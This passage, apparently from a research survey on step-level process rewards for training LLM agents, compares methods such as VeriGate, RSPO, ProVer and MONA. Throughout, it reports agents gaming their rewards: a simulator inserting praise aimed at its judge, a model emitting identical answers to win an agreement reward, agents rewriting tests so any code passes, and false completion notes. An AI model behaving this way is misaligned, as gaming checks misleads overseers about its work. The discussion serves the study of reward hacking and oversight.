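AgentPRM only compares responses to the same state, so using the reference policy's advantage has the same effect as using its Q. The new target is effectively an average of a noisy estimate of Q and a more reliable one. The more reliable estimate came from 70,000 attempts by the reference policy, so the comparison with the ordinary run is uneven. A fairer test would give the ordinary run 80,000 attempts too.

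The peak of 82% isn't strong evidence for shaping either, because Choudhury's unshaped run that later over-optimised its PRM reached the same peak with 10,000 attempts. Shaping seems to have improved stability instead. It takes little extra effort for a developer who already has many attempts by a decent policy. But it could limit the agent, since the reference policy's score for a step will be low if only a better policy could make use of that step.

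### Withdrawing the step reward

A developer can also use step scores early in training and then remove them. In the video-editing experiments described earlier, Zhao and colleagues gave the step reward a weight of 0.5 for the first 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next 10, and trained on outcomes alone for the last 20. The resulting agents did better on all four types of task than agents trained with the weight kept at 0.5.

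The agent scored 0.447 overall, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone. On the longest type of task, it beat outcome rewards by 0.092 and the fixed weight by 0.054. On the other types, it beat outcome rewards by at most 0.052. The agent had apparently kept useful habits from the early step rewards, such as inspecting the footage, while the later updates discouraged needless tool calls.

This remedy saves money because the developer stops paying for the judge, but it is hard to know when to stop. The right moment probably depends on the task and the judge, and a developer may have to watch one run go wrong to find it.

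### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses outcomes to decide when step scores count. If some attempts in a group succeed and others fail, it applies ordinary GRPO. If every attempt fails, GRPO has nothing to learn from, so *VeriGate* uses the PRM's step scores instead. Habits that exploit the PRM can still be rewarded in these failed groups, but not once another attempt at the same problem succeeds.

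Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it with and without this gate. The table shows their average results over six tests.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked final answers (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| One combined PRM score per solution | 10.0% |
| The same PRM score, with the gate | 26.7% |
| PRM scores for each step | 21.7% |
| PRM scores for each step, with the gate (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

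The gate made a large difference to both kinds of PRM reward. VeriGate's lead over GRPO was much smaller, at 3.0 points, and only 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains, which give a lot of weight to tests with low scores.

The PRM also influences training more than the word "gate" suggests. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in MATH and 83% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. Early in DM-PRM's WebShop training, the gate would have been open for most groups. The tasks that open the gate are also the hardest, and Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness much less well on hard problems.

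VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, so padding a solution with extra steps may still increase the reward in groups where every attempt fails. In one test, a second PRM rated solutions from the VeriGate policy higher than those from a policy trained on the combined PRM score (0.14 against 0.03), which suggests less exploitation. But both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

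VeriGate needs PRM scores for the failed groups but no extra rollouts. As the policy improves, fewer groups fail completely, so the PRM's influence shrinks without a schedule. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes Posterior-GRPO, a related method for writing code in which the process reward depends on the result of running the code.

### Exploring with one reward and learning from another

A PRM can also influence which attempts the agent makes without rewarding the final policy. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, repeat the following cycle:

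1. Copy the agent and train the copy on step rewards for three updates.
2. Let the copy attempt a batch of tasks, and replace its step rewards with the actual outcomes.
3. Train the original agent on outcomes for three updates. One-eighth of each batch comes from the copy's most successful attempts, and the rest from the agent's own attempts.
4. Discard the copy's attempts and start again.

The copy of the agent may learn to exploit the PRM, but its failed attempts get no reward when the original agent learns from them. Liu and colleagues added RSPO to GRPO, GiGPO and PPO and tested each combination on ALFWorld and WebShop, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The success rate rose in all 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 12 points. Many of the gains are no larger than the variation between the three runs, but improvement in all 12 comparisons is unlikely to be due to chance.

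RSPO needs about 2.3 times as many attempts as GRPO. By the paper's settings, each cycle uses 336 attempts to train the copy, 224 to collect its data and 336 from the original agent, while GRPO would use 384 for the same three updates. The extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement. With the smaller model on WebShop, RSPO with GRPO succeeded 70.6% of the time. Training the copy on outcomes instead of step rewards reduced this to 64.1%, slightly below the 65.1% for GRPO alone.

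RSPO's performance also depends on its settings. In a separate set of WebShop runs, GRPO had a success rate of 61.7% and RSPO 66.4%. The gain disappeared when the copy trained on step rewards for five or ten updates per cycle, perhaps because the copy had begun to exploit the PRM. Taking a quarter of each batch from the copy cut the success rate to 54.7%. Adding a lot of random noise to the step rewards cut it to 60.9%, so a poor PRM removed the gain but left the success rate only slightly below GRPO's.

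RSPO helps the agent find successful attempts but doesn't identify which steps made them succeed. When the base method is GRPO, every step in a successful attempt still gets the same credit. If the copy has learned to make needless tool calls and succeeds anyway, the original agent will learn those calls too.

### Choosing where to spend rollouts

*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores to decide which unfinished attempts get more rollouts. The method, PATR, starts four attempts at a task and scores them at regular intervals. It splits the most promising ones into two continuations each, lets others continue, and stops any that score far below the rest or repeat the same action six times. GRPO then trains the policy on the outcomes of all these attempts.

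This is one of the few tests on long software-engineering tasks, with up to 50 turns per attempt. After training, a 4-billion-parameter agent solved 27.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 22.2% after ordinary GRPO. When the researchers split randomly chosen attempts, the agent solved 24.8%, only 12 tasks fewer than with the PRM. That difference could easily be chance, so much of the gain may come from branching itself.

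PATR's scores can still affect the reward indirectly. The method treats attempts it stops early as negative examples, so a wrong score can cause an attempt that would have succeeded to be counted as a failure. The stopping rule is cautious, since PATR only stops an attempt that scores more than 0.5 below the median on a scale from 0 to 1. But Li and colleagues warn that their PRM may favour actions with longer responses, which would lead PATR to explore those actions more.

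### Checking the judge's proposal with rollouts

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, a method in which a judge picks out a few steps and ProVer then tests whether they helped. It works on groups of eight attempts in which one to three succeeded. A language model compares the shortest successful attempt with the failures and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have made the difference. ProVer restores the environment to its state just before the segment and runs the current policy to the end eight times, then does the same from just after the segment.

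Suppose two of the eight continuations from before the segment succeed, and six of the eight from after it. The estimated advantage of the segment is

6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5

The standard error is

√[(0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 8] ≈ 0.22

The segment probably helped, but a rough 95% range for its true advantage is 0.08 to 0.92. ProVer adds the estimated advantage, here 0.5, to the GRPO advantage, which in this paper is the attempt's reward minus the group average. If two of the original eight attempts succeeded, each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75, and steps in the chosen segment get 1.25.

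ProVer ignores negative estimates, which biases its bonuses upward. If a segment makes no difference and the policy succeeds half the time from both the segment's start and end, the estimate will still be positive about 40% of the time, and the average bonus will be about 0.1. More continuations would reduce this bias but take more compute. Jung and colleagues acknowledge the bias and note that the method can't separate the effects of individual actions within a segment.

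They trained two small Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. The table shows average success across the three.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Judge scores each action directly (CriticSearch) | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Neither simply making more attempts nor choosing segments at random helped. With random segments, the larger model averaged 59.7%, and only 19.5% of segments on the search questions had a positive estimate, compared with 62.5% of the segments the judge chose. The judge doesn't need to be especially capable. The average was 62.8% with a 9-billion-parameter open model as the judge and 62.4% with GPT-5.4, the largest judge tested. The paper reports variation across three evaluation runs, which may understate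 the variation between training runs, so small differences between these averages mean little.

Testing one segment takes 16 continuations, far fewer than running eight from every step. For the larger model, ProVer made the policy generate 2% to 17% more text, and the judge cost 4 to 11 cents per update. Each update took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on the search questions.

An exploitable judge does limited damage in ProVer. If the judge proposes a useless segment, ProVer wastes 16 continuations and may add a small bonus by chance. But like other methods that run continuations from the middle of an attempt, ProVer needs an environment that can return to an earlier state.

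ProVer also has no effect on groups in which every attempt fails. VeriGate covers exactly those groups, so a developer could combine the two, but the PRM's scores would then go unchecked where the agent most needs help.

### When there is no reliable outcome check

All the methods that rely on outcomes get weaker if the outcome check makes mistakes. Random mistakes mainly waste data. The programs that Lù and colleagues tested on web tasks recognised only 56% of successes. If such a check never passed a failure, true success rates of 25% and 75% would appear as 14% and 42%. ProVer's expected estimate would fall from 0.5 to 0.28 while its standard error stayed at about 0.21, so a clear improvement would become hard to distinguish from noise.

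Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because these methods can amplify them. Suppose an agent writes a false note claiming to have finished part of a task, and the language model judging the final result accepts it. More continuations from the note will pass, so ProVer will measure a real rise in the pass rate and reward the note. RSPO selects the copy's highest-scoring attempts, so it will favour any that passed by mistake. With VeriGate, a single false pass in an otherwise failed group switches off the PRM and gives the false success a large advantage.

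Zhao and colleagues' largest gain from withdrawing the step reward has a similar limitation, because it came on the type of task that only a language model judged. The same outcome judge supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain a human editor would recognise.

Developers could check only some of the tasks reliably, for example by paying people to inspect them. Cheng and colleagues' experiment, in which a tenth of the problems had known answers, suggests that this can stabilise training. However, they chose those problems at random. If a developer can check only the easy or routine tasks, an agent might learn to do those properly and still exploit the judge on the rest.

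## What happens when an agent judges its own steps?

When a developer has no reliable way to check outcomes, the agent itself is the most convenient judge. Self-judging can improve an agent if its judgements contain information that its actions don't yet use. If the agent makes the same mistakes when judging as when acting, training reinforces them. In the most direct test on agents, rewarding an agent according to its own ratings of its steps helped, but the agent also received a reward based on checked outcomes throughout.

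### Three arrangements

A developer can copy the agent before training and use the frozen copy as the judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does this for open-ended reasoning tasks. The copy gives one verdict on a whole response, and the method uses the copy's internal computation to divide that verdict among the tokens. A frozen judge can't become more lenient during training, but it also can't become more capable, and the agent may start to take steps that the copy would never have taken.

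In the second arrangement, the judge shares the agent's weights, so every update changes both. The judge can improve as the agent learns about the task, but it can also become more lenient, because leniency raises the reward. *PAIR* (2026) computes step rewards from the agent's internal representations rather than from a written judgement.

The third arrangement uses a judge from another model family, meaning one that a different developer trained on different data. This is the usual alternative to self-judging. Developers hope the two models will make different mistakes.

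### Where could the extra information come from?

A language model's verdict on its own step can contain new information for two reasons. The earlier result that a policy's own exact advantage adds nothing to the outcome reward doesn't rule this out, because the verdict isn't the exact advantage.

Checking a result can be easier than producing it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) call this a gap between generation and verification, and expect it in mathematics, games and agent tasks with clear goals. Our household agent may need 20 moves to find a mug, but it can confirm that the mug is in the cabinet by looking inside. The gap is smaller for intermediate steps. Judging whether the agent was right to search the kitchen before the bedroom takes much the same knowledge as choosing which to search first.

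The judge can also see what the agent couldn't see when it acted. If the agent tries to heat the mug and the game returns "Nothing happens", the same model can tell that the command failed. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to web agents. After each attempt, a language model looks at what happened after every action and scores the action from −3 to +3, with scores closer to zero when it is less certain. Hindsight is most useful when the result is visible and clearly connected to the action. It won't help if the agent misreads the result in the same way both times.

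### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose that an agent takes 100 steps, 70 of them right, and that the judge accepts 90% of the right ones, or 63. If it also accepts 20% of the 30 wrong steps, or 6, then 63 of the 69 accepted steps (91%) are right. A judge that shares the agent's blind spots might accept 80% of the wrong steps, or 24, and then only 63 of the 87 accepted steps (72%) are right.

Suppose the agent trains on the accepted steps until its own steps have the same mix of right and wrong, then repeats the process. If the acceptance rates stay constant, each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong steps by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 with the first judge and by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 with the second. Matching one round with the first judge therefore takes 13 rounds with the second.

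Assuming constant rates is optimistic, though, because a judge with blind spots accepts the same kinds of mistake every time. The first round removes the mistakes the judge can recognise and leaves the rest. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Wrong steps that the judge accepts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% each round | 70% | 91% | 98% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
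| A random 80% each round | 70% | 72% | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| The same 20% every round | 70% | 91% | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| The same 80% every round | 70% | 72% | 70% | 68% | 63% |

In the last two rows, accuracy rises once and then falls, because the judge accepts every remaining mistake but still rejects a tenth of the correct steps. With the worst judge, the share of steps it accepts grows from 87% to 94% as accuracy falls from 70% to 63%. A developer who watched only the judge's scores would think training was going well. The decline depends on the judge rejecting correct steps at random. If it rejected the same correct steps every time, accuracy would stay at 72%.

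A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the checks an agent runs before it saves a new instruction. If two checks each accept 20% of harmful changes, requiring both to accept a change reduces the rate to 4% when their errors are independent, but leaves it at 20% when they accept the same harmful changes.

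### From self-rewarding to self-agreement

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had one model write several answers to each prompt, grade them, and train on its own preferences. Over three rounds, both its answers and its grading improved. A 2025 successor, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model compare individual steps of mathematics solutions and also reported gains over several rounds.

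Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) review self-improving systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and conclude that most self-improvement loops level off quickly without outside help. One of their examples is Self-Refine, where a model criticises and revises its own answers but stops improving after a few iterations. They also cite evidence that models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback.

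Shafayat and colleagues studied much longer training, with a reward based on agreement instead of a written verdict. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answered each problem 32 times, and each answer earned 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The model was not told which answers were correct.

This worked well at first. The model's average accuracy on three tests with new problems roughly doubled at its peak. When it trained on two easier datasets, its accuracy peaked about as high as when it was rewarded for matching the correct answers. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance that training with correct answers achieved. But accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with correct answers kept improving the model.

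The agreement reward rose sharply as accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem, which earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes the same danger in self-rewarding methods more generally and tries to avoid it by separating the reward from the current policy.

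Agreement can do harm even when a model hasn't collapsed this completely. Suppose our agent is holding the cold mug and takes it straight to the cabinet 60% of the time. That mistake will be the majority choice in 68% of groups of five attempts, so training will usually make it more common.

In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analysed whether encouraging the model to try a wider range of answers would help. They proved, for a simplified model of training on one problem, that exploration which treats all answers alike doesn't change how they rank by probability, so it can keep the right answer from disappearing but can't overturn a wrong majority. In their tests on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but it lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. An outside check could still find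 the correct answers, but the model couldn't identify them itself.

Agreement is an even weaker signal for an agent's steps. An agent looking for a mug can reasonably start with any of several drawers, and rewarding the most common choice would only teach it to open the same drawer every time.

### An agent that rates its own progress

The closest test of self-judged steps in agents comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*. In their method, Self-Guide, the agent pauses before each action, writes a short reason, and rates its latest step as positive, neutral or negative. It can see the result of its previous action when it does this. The rating then helps it choose the next action. During training, the ratings also become rewards of +0.1, 0 and −0.1, so the reward for an attempt is

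outcome reward + λ × sum of the agent's ratings

where λ is a weight that changes during training.

The researchers trained three Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game with simple science experiments. The table gives average success rates across the three models.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO, with ratings as guidance only | GRPO, with ratings as guidance and reward |
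|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 81.0% | 88.3% | 94.0% |
| ScienceWorld | 55.3% | 61.5% | 64.2% |
| WebShop | 56.5% | 67.7% | 71.6% |

Both uses of the ratings helped in all nine combinations of model and task. But about two-thirds of the total gain came from having the agent assess its progress before acting. Using the ratings as a reward added 4.1 points on average, and only 0.8 points in one case.

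Self-Guide also doesn't assign credit to individual steps, because it adds up the ratings before GRPO calculates one advantage for the whole attempt. But when every attempt in a group fails, the ratings can still distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones.

An obvious weakness of the reward formula is that the agent writes the ratings itself, so training can teach it to write "positive" more often. An ALFWorld attempt can last 50 steps. If success adds 1 to the reward and λ is 1, a failed attempt with 50 positive ratings gets a reward of 5.0, more than the 2.0 for a successful attempt with ten.

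Wang and colleagues limited this risk by changing λ over 100 training steps. It was zero for the first 40, rose to 1 over the next ten, stayed there for 20, and fell back towards zero over another ten. The last 20 steps relied almost entirely on outcomes. The schedule made a large difference to the smallest model on WebShop:

| Use of the self-ratings as a reward | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| Full weight from the start | 39.7% |
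| None (guidance only) | 49.2% |
| Introduced late and never reduced | 53.2% |
| Introduced late and then reduced | 56.3% |

Rewarding the agent's ratings from the start was about ten points worse than not rewarding them, probably because an untrained agent is a poor judge of an unfamiliar task. Before any training, guidance from its own ratings raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20.3% to 58.6% on ALFWorld, but only from 11.3% to 17.6% on WebShop.

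There is some evidence that the judge improved along with the agent. When the researchers kept the policy fixed and took the ratings from later and later checkpoints, the policy's performance rose. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate the ratings of a 32-billion-parameter one before reinforcement learning began. Using those ratings as a reward made training unstable, perhaps because they came from a fixed set of attempts that soon stopped resembling the agent's own.

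### Praise written for the judge

A policy can also influence a judge by praising its own work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that simulates environments for training agents. It predicts what a terminal, website or phone would show after a command. A language model scored these predictions on qualities such as accuracy and realism.

The simulator learned to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the predicted output. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

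The Qwen team added a program that could check some predictions exactly. They told the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output was possible. They also hid the simulator's reasoning from the judge so that praise in the reasoning couldn't affect the score. They weighted the judge's score and the program's check nine to one.

How much protection this gives depends on what the ratio means. If it sets the weights of two scores, each out of 25, for the same prediction, passing the program's check is worth 2.5 points. Praise that raised the judge's average rating from 3 to 4 out of 5 would add 4.5 points, more than making up for a failed check. If the ratio is instead the share of predictions that each method scores, praise has no effect on a tenth of them but still raises the score on the rest.

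Although the simulator wasn't judging itself, a self-judging agent could easily develop the same habit, because a model that tends to write confident reports may also tend to judge them correct.

An agent can be optimised to exploit its judge without changing any weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote an agent's prompt to improve its score from a judge. Because the judge strongly favoured certain keywords, the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The researchers had adjusted this judge until it agreed with people on 80% of cases in a small sample, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

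### Mistakes that an agent saves for later

Some agents improve by keeping notes on past attempts, while their weights stay fixed. A high score makes an attempt more likely to influence later ones, so a wrong score can have much the same effect as a wrong reward. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and grade themselves without seeing the correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers didn't check correctness in the same way for each one.

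They then tested whether other judges could correct Haiku's grades. Before correction, the correlation between Haiku's grades and the truth was only 0.22.

| Judge | Correlation of its verdicts with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's | Grades' correlation with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
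| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A judge that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

A model from another company was barely better at judging Haiku's answers than Haiku was when it judged them a second time, and averaging the judgements of three such models didn't help. Even when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Letting the judge look up evidence helped much more, because it gave the judge information that the agent didn't have when it answered.

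The error correlations may exaggerate how many blind spots the models share. Asadolahi and colleagues define each error as a score minus the true value, so two errors that share a true value can correlate even if the scores are unrelated. The small improvement after correction is stronger evidence that the other company's judges couldn't fix the problem.

The paper also offers a simple model of repeated rounds. If *w* is the share of trusted memories that are wrong, the agent's error rate is

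*e* = *e*₀ + κ*w*

where *e*₀ is its error rate when all its trusted memories are right, and κ measures how much wrong memories mislead it. The judge accepts a share *s* of right attempts and a share *l* of wrong ones, so the wrong share of newly trusted memories is

*el* / [*el* + (1 − *e*)*s*]

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated κ at about 0.38 for an agent that writes database queries. With that value, and with *e*₀ = 0.3 and *s* = 0.9 from the earlier example, a judge that accepts 20% of wrong attempts produces a memory that settles at 10% wrong and an agent error rate that settles at 34%. If the judge accepts 80% of wrong attempts, 44% of memories end up wrong and the error rate reaches 47%. Only 28% of the attempts this more lenient judge accepts in the first round are wrong, but that share rises to 44% as the agent learns from its saved mistakes.

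Self-graded memory was still better than none in the researchers' test on database queries. The agent answered 52.4% of the queries correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% when the researchers lowered the scores of memories that a separate check had flagged as doubtful.

An agent can draw the wrong lessons from its attempts even when it is told correctly whether they succeeded. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two memory methods on web tasks, telling the agent the true result of each attempt. In the benchmark's default order, which starts with easier tasks, one of the methods raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which could be chance. When they shuffled the tasks, the success rate fell to 4.5 points below that of an agent with no memory. The memory methods also increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24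 comparisons.

The agent knew whether it had succeeded, but it had to work out which steps mattered. Some of its notes recommended using APIs, although it could only use a browser. Better descriptions of the environment and tasks, along with more feedback, recovered only 31% of the loss from shuffling. An agent that judges its own steps in training faces the same problem, because it can wrongly explain even a correct final result.

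### A collapse that wasn't the judge's fault

A model can also collapse when its reward comes from an external check. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems, giving it a reward of 1 when its code passed an automated check that ran it. In one long run, success rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Lin saw similar rises and falls in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes.

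The grader's own success rate fell, so the model wasn't exploiting the grader. Lin's explanation is that training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model's behaviour until it lost its more general programming ability. The training method, a basic form of reinforcement learning that didn't normalise rewards within each group, probably contributed. Shafayat and colleagues' model kept improving when they trained it on correct answers with a different method.

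Developers can tell the two problems apart by comparing the reward with success on an independent test. When a policy exploits its judge, the reward rises while test success falls, as happened with self-agreement. When the optimisation itself is unstable, both fall, and replacing the judge won't fix it.

A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. In the first of three successive 50-step runs, success peaked at 100% but ended at 6% without the penalty and 7% with it. Lin suggests that the penalty tied the model to an already damaged version of itself. That could explain the later runs but not the first, which started from an undamaged model.

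Keeping the best checkpoint helped more. Continuing from step 50 of the long run gave 81% success after another 20 steps, while continuing from step 150 gave 0%. Over ten successive short runs, stopping soon after the expected peak and carrying the best checkpoint forward raised final success from 11.8% to 22.2%. Switching to GRPO gave 20.7%, but success still fell by about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run. Combining GRPO with early stopping averaged 17.0%, because one of the three chains collapsed in its final run.

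### Which safeguards work for agents?

Researchers have tested most of the proposed safeguards on single answers and have done much less with agents' steps.

| Safeguard | Evidence from agents' step rewards | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a checked outcome reward | Self-Guide improved three models on three tasks | The Qwen team added exact checks to an environment simulator's reward |
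| A judge from another family | Several methods use one, without a matched comparison with self-judging | Better than self-judging for following instructions, but little help with factual memories |
| A frozen judge | Fixed PRMs can be exploited, and ratings learned in advance were unstable in Self-Guide | Fixed answer labels prevented collapse in mathematics |
| Stopping on held-out outcomes | No direct test with a self-judging agent | Worked in mathematics and partly in programming |

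The best-supported approach is to add a checked outcome reward. In Self-Guide, every attempt received one, and the agent's own ratings had full weight for only a fifth of training. But this doesn't show what happens when the outcome check is missing or unreliable, which is when a developer would most want the agent to judge its own steps. In mathematics, as described earlier, known answers for a tenth of the problems stabilised training with a PRM. Nobody has shown that a similar share would be enough for an agent that rates its own steps.

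The evidence for using another model family is mixed. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, rewarded a model with 0.5 billion parameters for responses to which a second model assigned a high probability. Other language models then compared its responses from before and after training. The trained model won 70.0% of the time when the second model was a Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters, and 63.0% when it was a copy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

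The Gemma model was also much larger, so its family may not have been the reason. A Gemma model with only 270 million parameters produced a lower win rate than the copy. But a Qwen model three times the size of the copy brought no further gain, so size isn't the whole explanation either. Even a judge with random weights produced a win rate of 55.8%, so some of the improvement did not come from good judgement.

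These results don't contradict Asadolahi and colleagues' finding that judges from another company shared Haiku's errors, because a more capable model can recognise a better-written response and still get an obscure fact wrong. A developer can measure how well another model detects a particular agent's mistakes by testing it on a sample of that agent's steps with human labels. This is more informative than the judge's overall accuracy, because two judges with the same accuracy may miss very different mistakes.

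Freezing the judge prevents it from drifting towards leniency. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on the answer to every problem before training, then kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated labels. Fixing answer labels is easier than freezing a judge of steps. A mathematics problem keeps the same answer whatever the policy writes, so a persuasive new mistake doesn't change the stored label. An agent keeps producing new steps that a frozen judge has to score, and it can still learn which steps the judge overrates, as Choudhury's agent apparently did with a fixed PRM.

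Updating the judge during training can help if something outside the loop keeps it accurate. In video generation, *CoRe* (2026) compared a fixed reward model with one that kept learning from real videos. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew during training with the fixed model but stayed near zero with the updated one. The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues warns that updating the judge alone isn't enough, because the policy and the judge may converge on a new form of exploitation. A self-judging agent is especially vulnerable to this because each update changes both.

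The simplest safeguard is to use outcomes on held-out tasks to decide when to stop training, and it works whether the judge or the optimisation is at fault. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same time on every test, so 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 174, was enough to choose a good stopping point. If an agent succeeds on half of 174 tasks, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline of one or two points. The held-out tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work, including the parts that a program can't check.

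## Does rewarding steps make agents easier to oversee?

Step rewards can make an agent easier to oversee if an overseer decides which steps deserve a reward before seeing where they lead. Most PRMs for agents instead reward steps that tend to lead to success, so any flaw in how the developer measures success also distorts the step rewards. Even approved steps can add up to an exploit if training lets later rewards reinforce earlier steps. A method called MONA prevents later rewards from doing this, but makes the agent somewhat less capable.

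### The case for supervising the process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) says developers can judge a system by how well it has worked so far, or by whether each part of its work makes sense and fits with the others. Engineers relied on the second way to judge that the James Webb Space Telescope would work, because they couldn't first test their plan on many similar telescopes.

Ought gives two arguments for training AI systems on their process rather than on outcomes. First, some tasks have no usable outcomes, such as a 30-year forecast, which would take 30 years to grade. Second, outcome-based training rewards whatever raises the measurement, which for a capable enough system could include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If the measurement plays no part in training, nothing rewards the system for gaming it, which Ought calls "safety by construction". In practice, process-based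 training means breaking long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately, and favouring actions that look good before their results are known.

Ought also doubted that developers would stick with this approach. Training a whole system on one metric nearly always improves that metric, and systems trained this way had already replaced more structured ones in vision and language. Once developers tune the parts for overall results, people may no longer be able to understand each part on its own.

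When Lightman and colleagues introduced their mathematics PRM, they made the related claim that process supervision more directly rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI, where they worked, suggested that the method might be "both more performant and more aligned", but said it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. Lightman and colleagues trained no policy, so they couldn't test the claim about alignment. When Uesato and colleagues trained policies, those trained with a PRM showed about as much faulty reasoning as those trained with an ORM.

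### Approved steps and successful steps

The safety argument is about steps that a person or trusted judge approves of in advance, and it doesn't carry over to steps rewarded because they led to success. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a date calculation and gets a reward of 1 if every test passes. One test is faulty because it passes only if the program returns 29 February 2023, a date that doesn't exist. The chances of success below are made up.

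| Next step | Chance that all tests pass (Q) | Would a careful reviewer approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the test alone and report the fault | 5% | Yes |
| Correct the expected date and report the change | 60% | Yes, if the agent may edit tests |
| Rewrite the test so that any code passes | 80% | No |

If an agent rewrites a test to disable it, a process reward model trained on rollouts would give that step the highest score, even though it is the worst one, because it makes passing more likely. More accurate estimates wouldn't change the ranking. Scoring progress or using potential-based shaping wouldn't help either, because disabling the test would still earn more reward than leaving it intact, as it does under the outcome reward.

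The developer could fix this case by running a protected copy of a corrected test, but only after noticing the problem. OpenAI reports that a coding agent in training found two exploits that affected nearly all of its training environments. A separate model that read the agent's reasoning and actions was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

### How MONA works

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which an exploit needs at least two steps that wouldn't earn the reward separately. Training works as follows:

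1. The agent takes an action.
2. An overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
3. The training program adds this approval to any immediate reward for the action.
4. It updates the policy on that sum alone.

Leaving out discounting, the credit for the action at step *t* is

ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

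MONA: *r*ₜ + approvalₜ

The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer can approve of a step that will help much later. But the overseer has to see why the step is useful.

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an agent writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code that is rewarded mainly for how many of those tests it passes. A language model scores the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.1, and the agent's code earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the easy ones.

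| Tests the agent wrote | Ordinary credit for writing them | MONA credit for writing them |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Unlike ordinary training, MONA doesn't make the agent more likely to write easy tests, even though the overseer never noticed that they were easy. But it doesn't favour thorough tests either, so an agent that already wrote easy tests would have no reason to stop unless the overseer also valued coverage.

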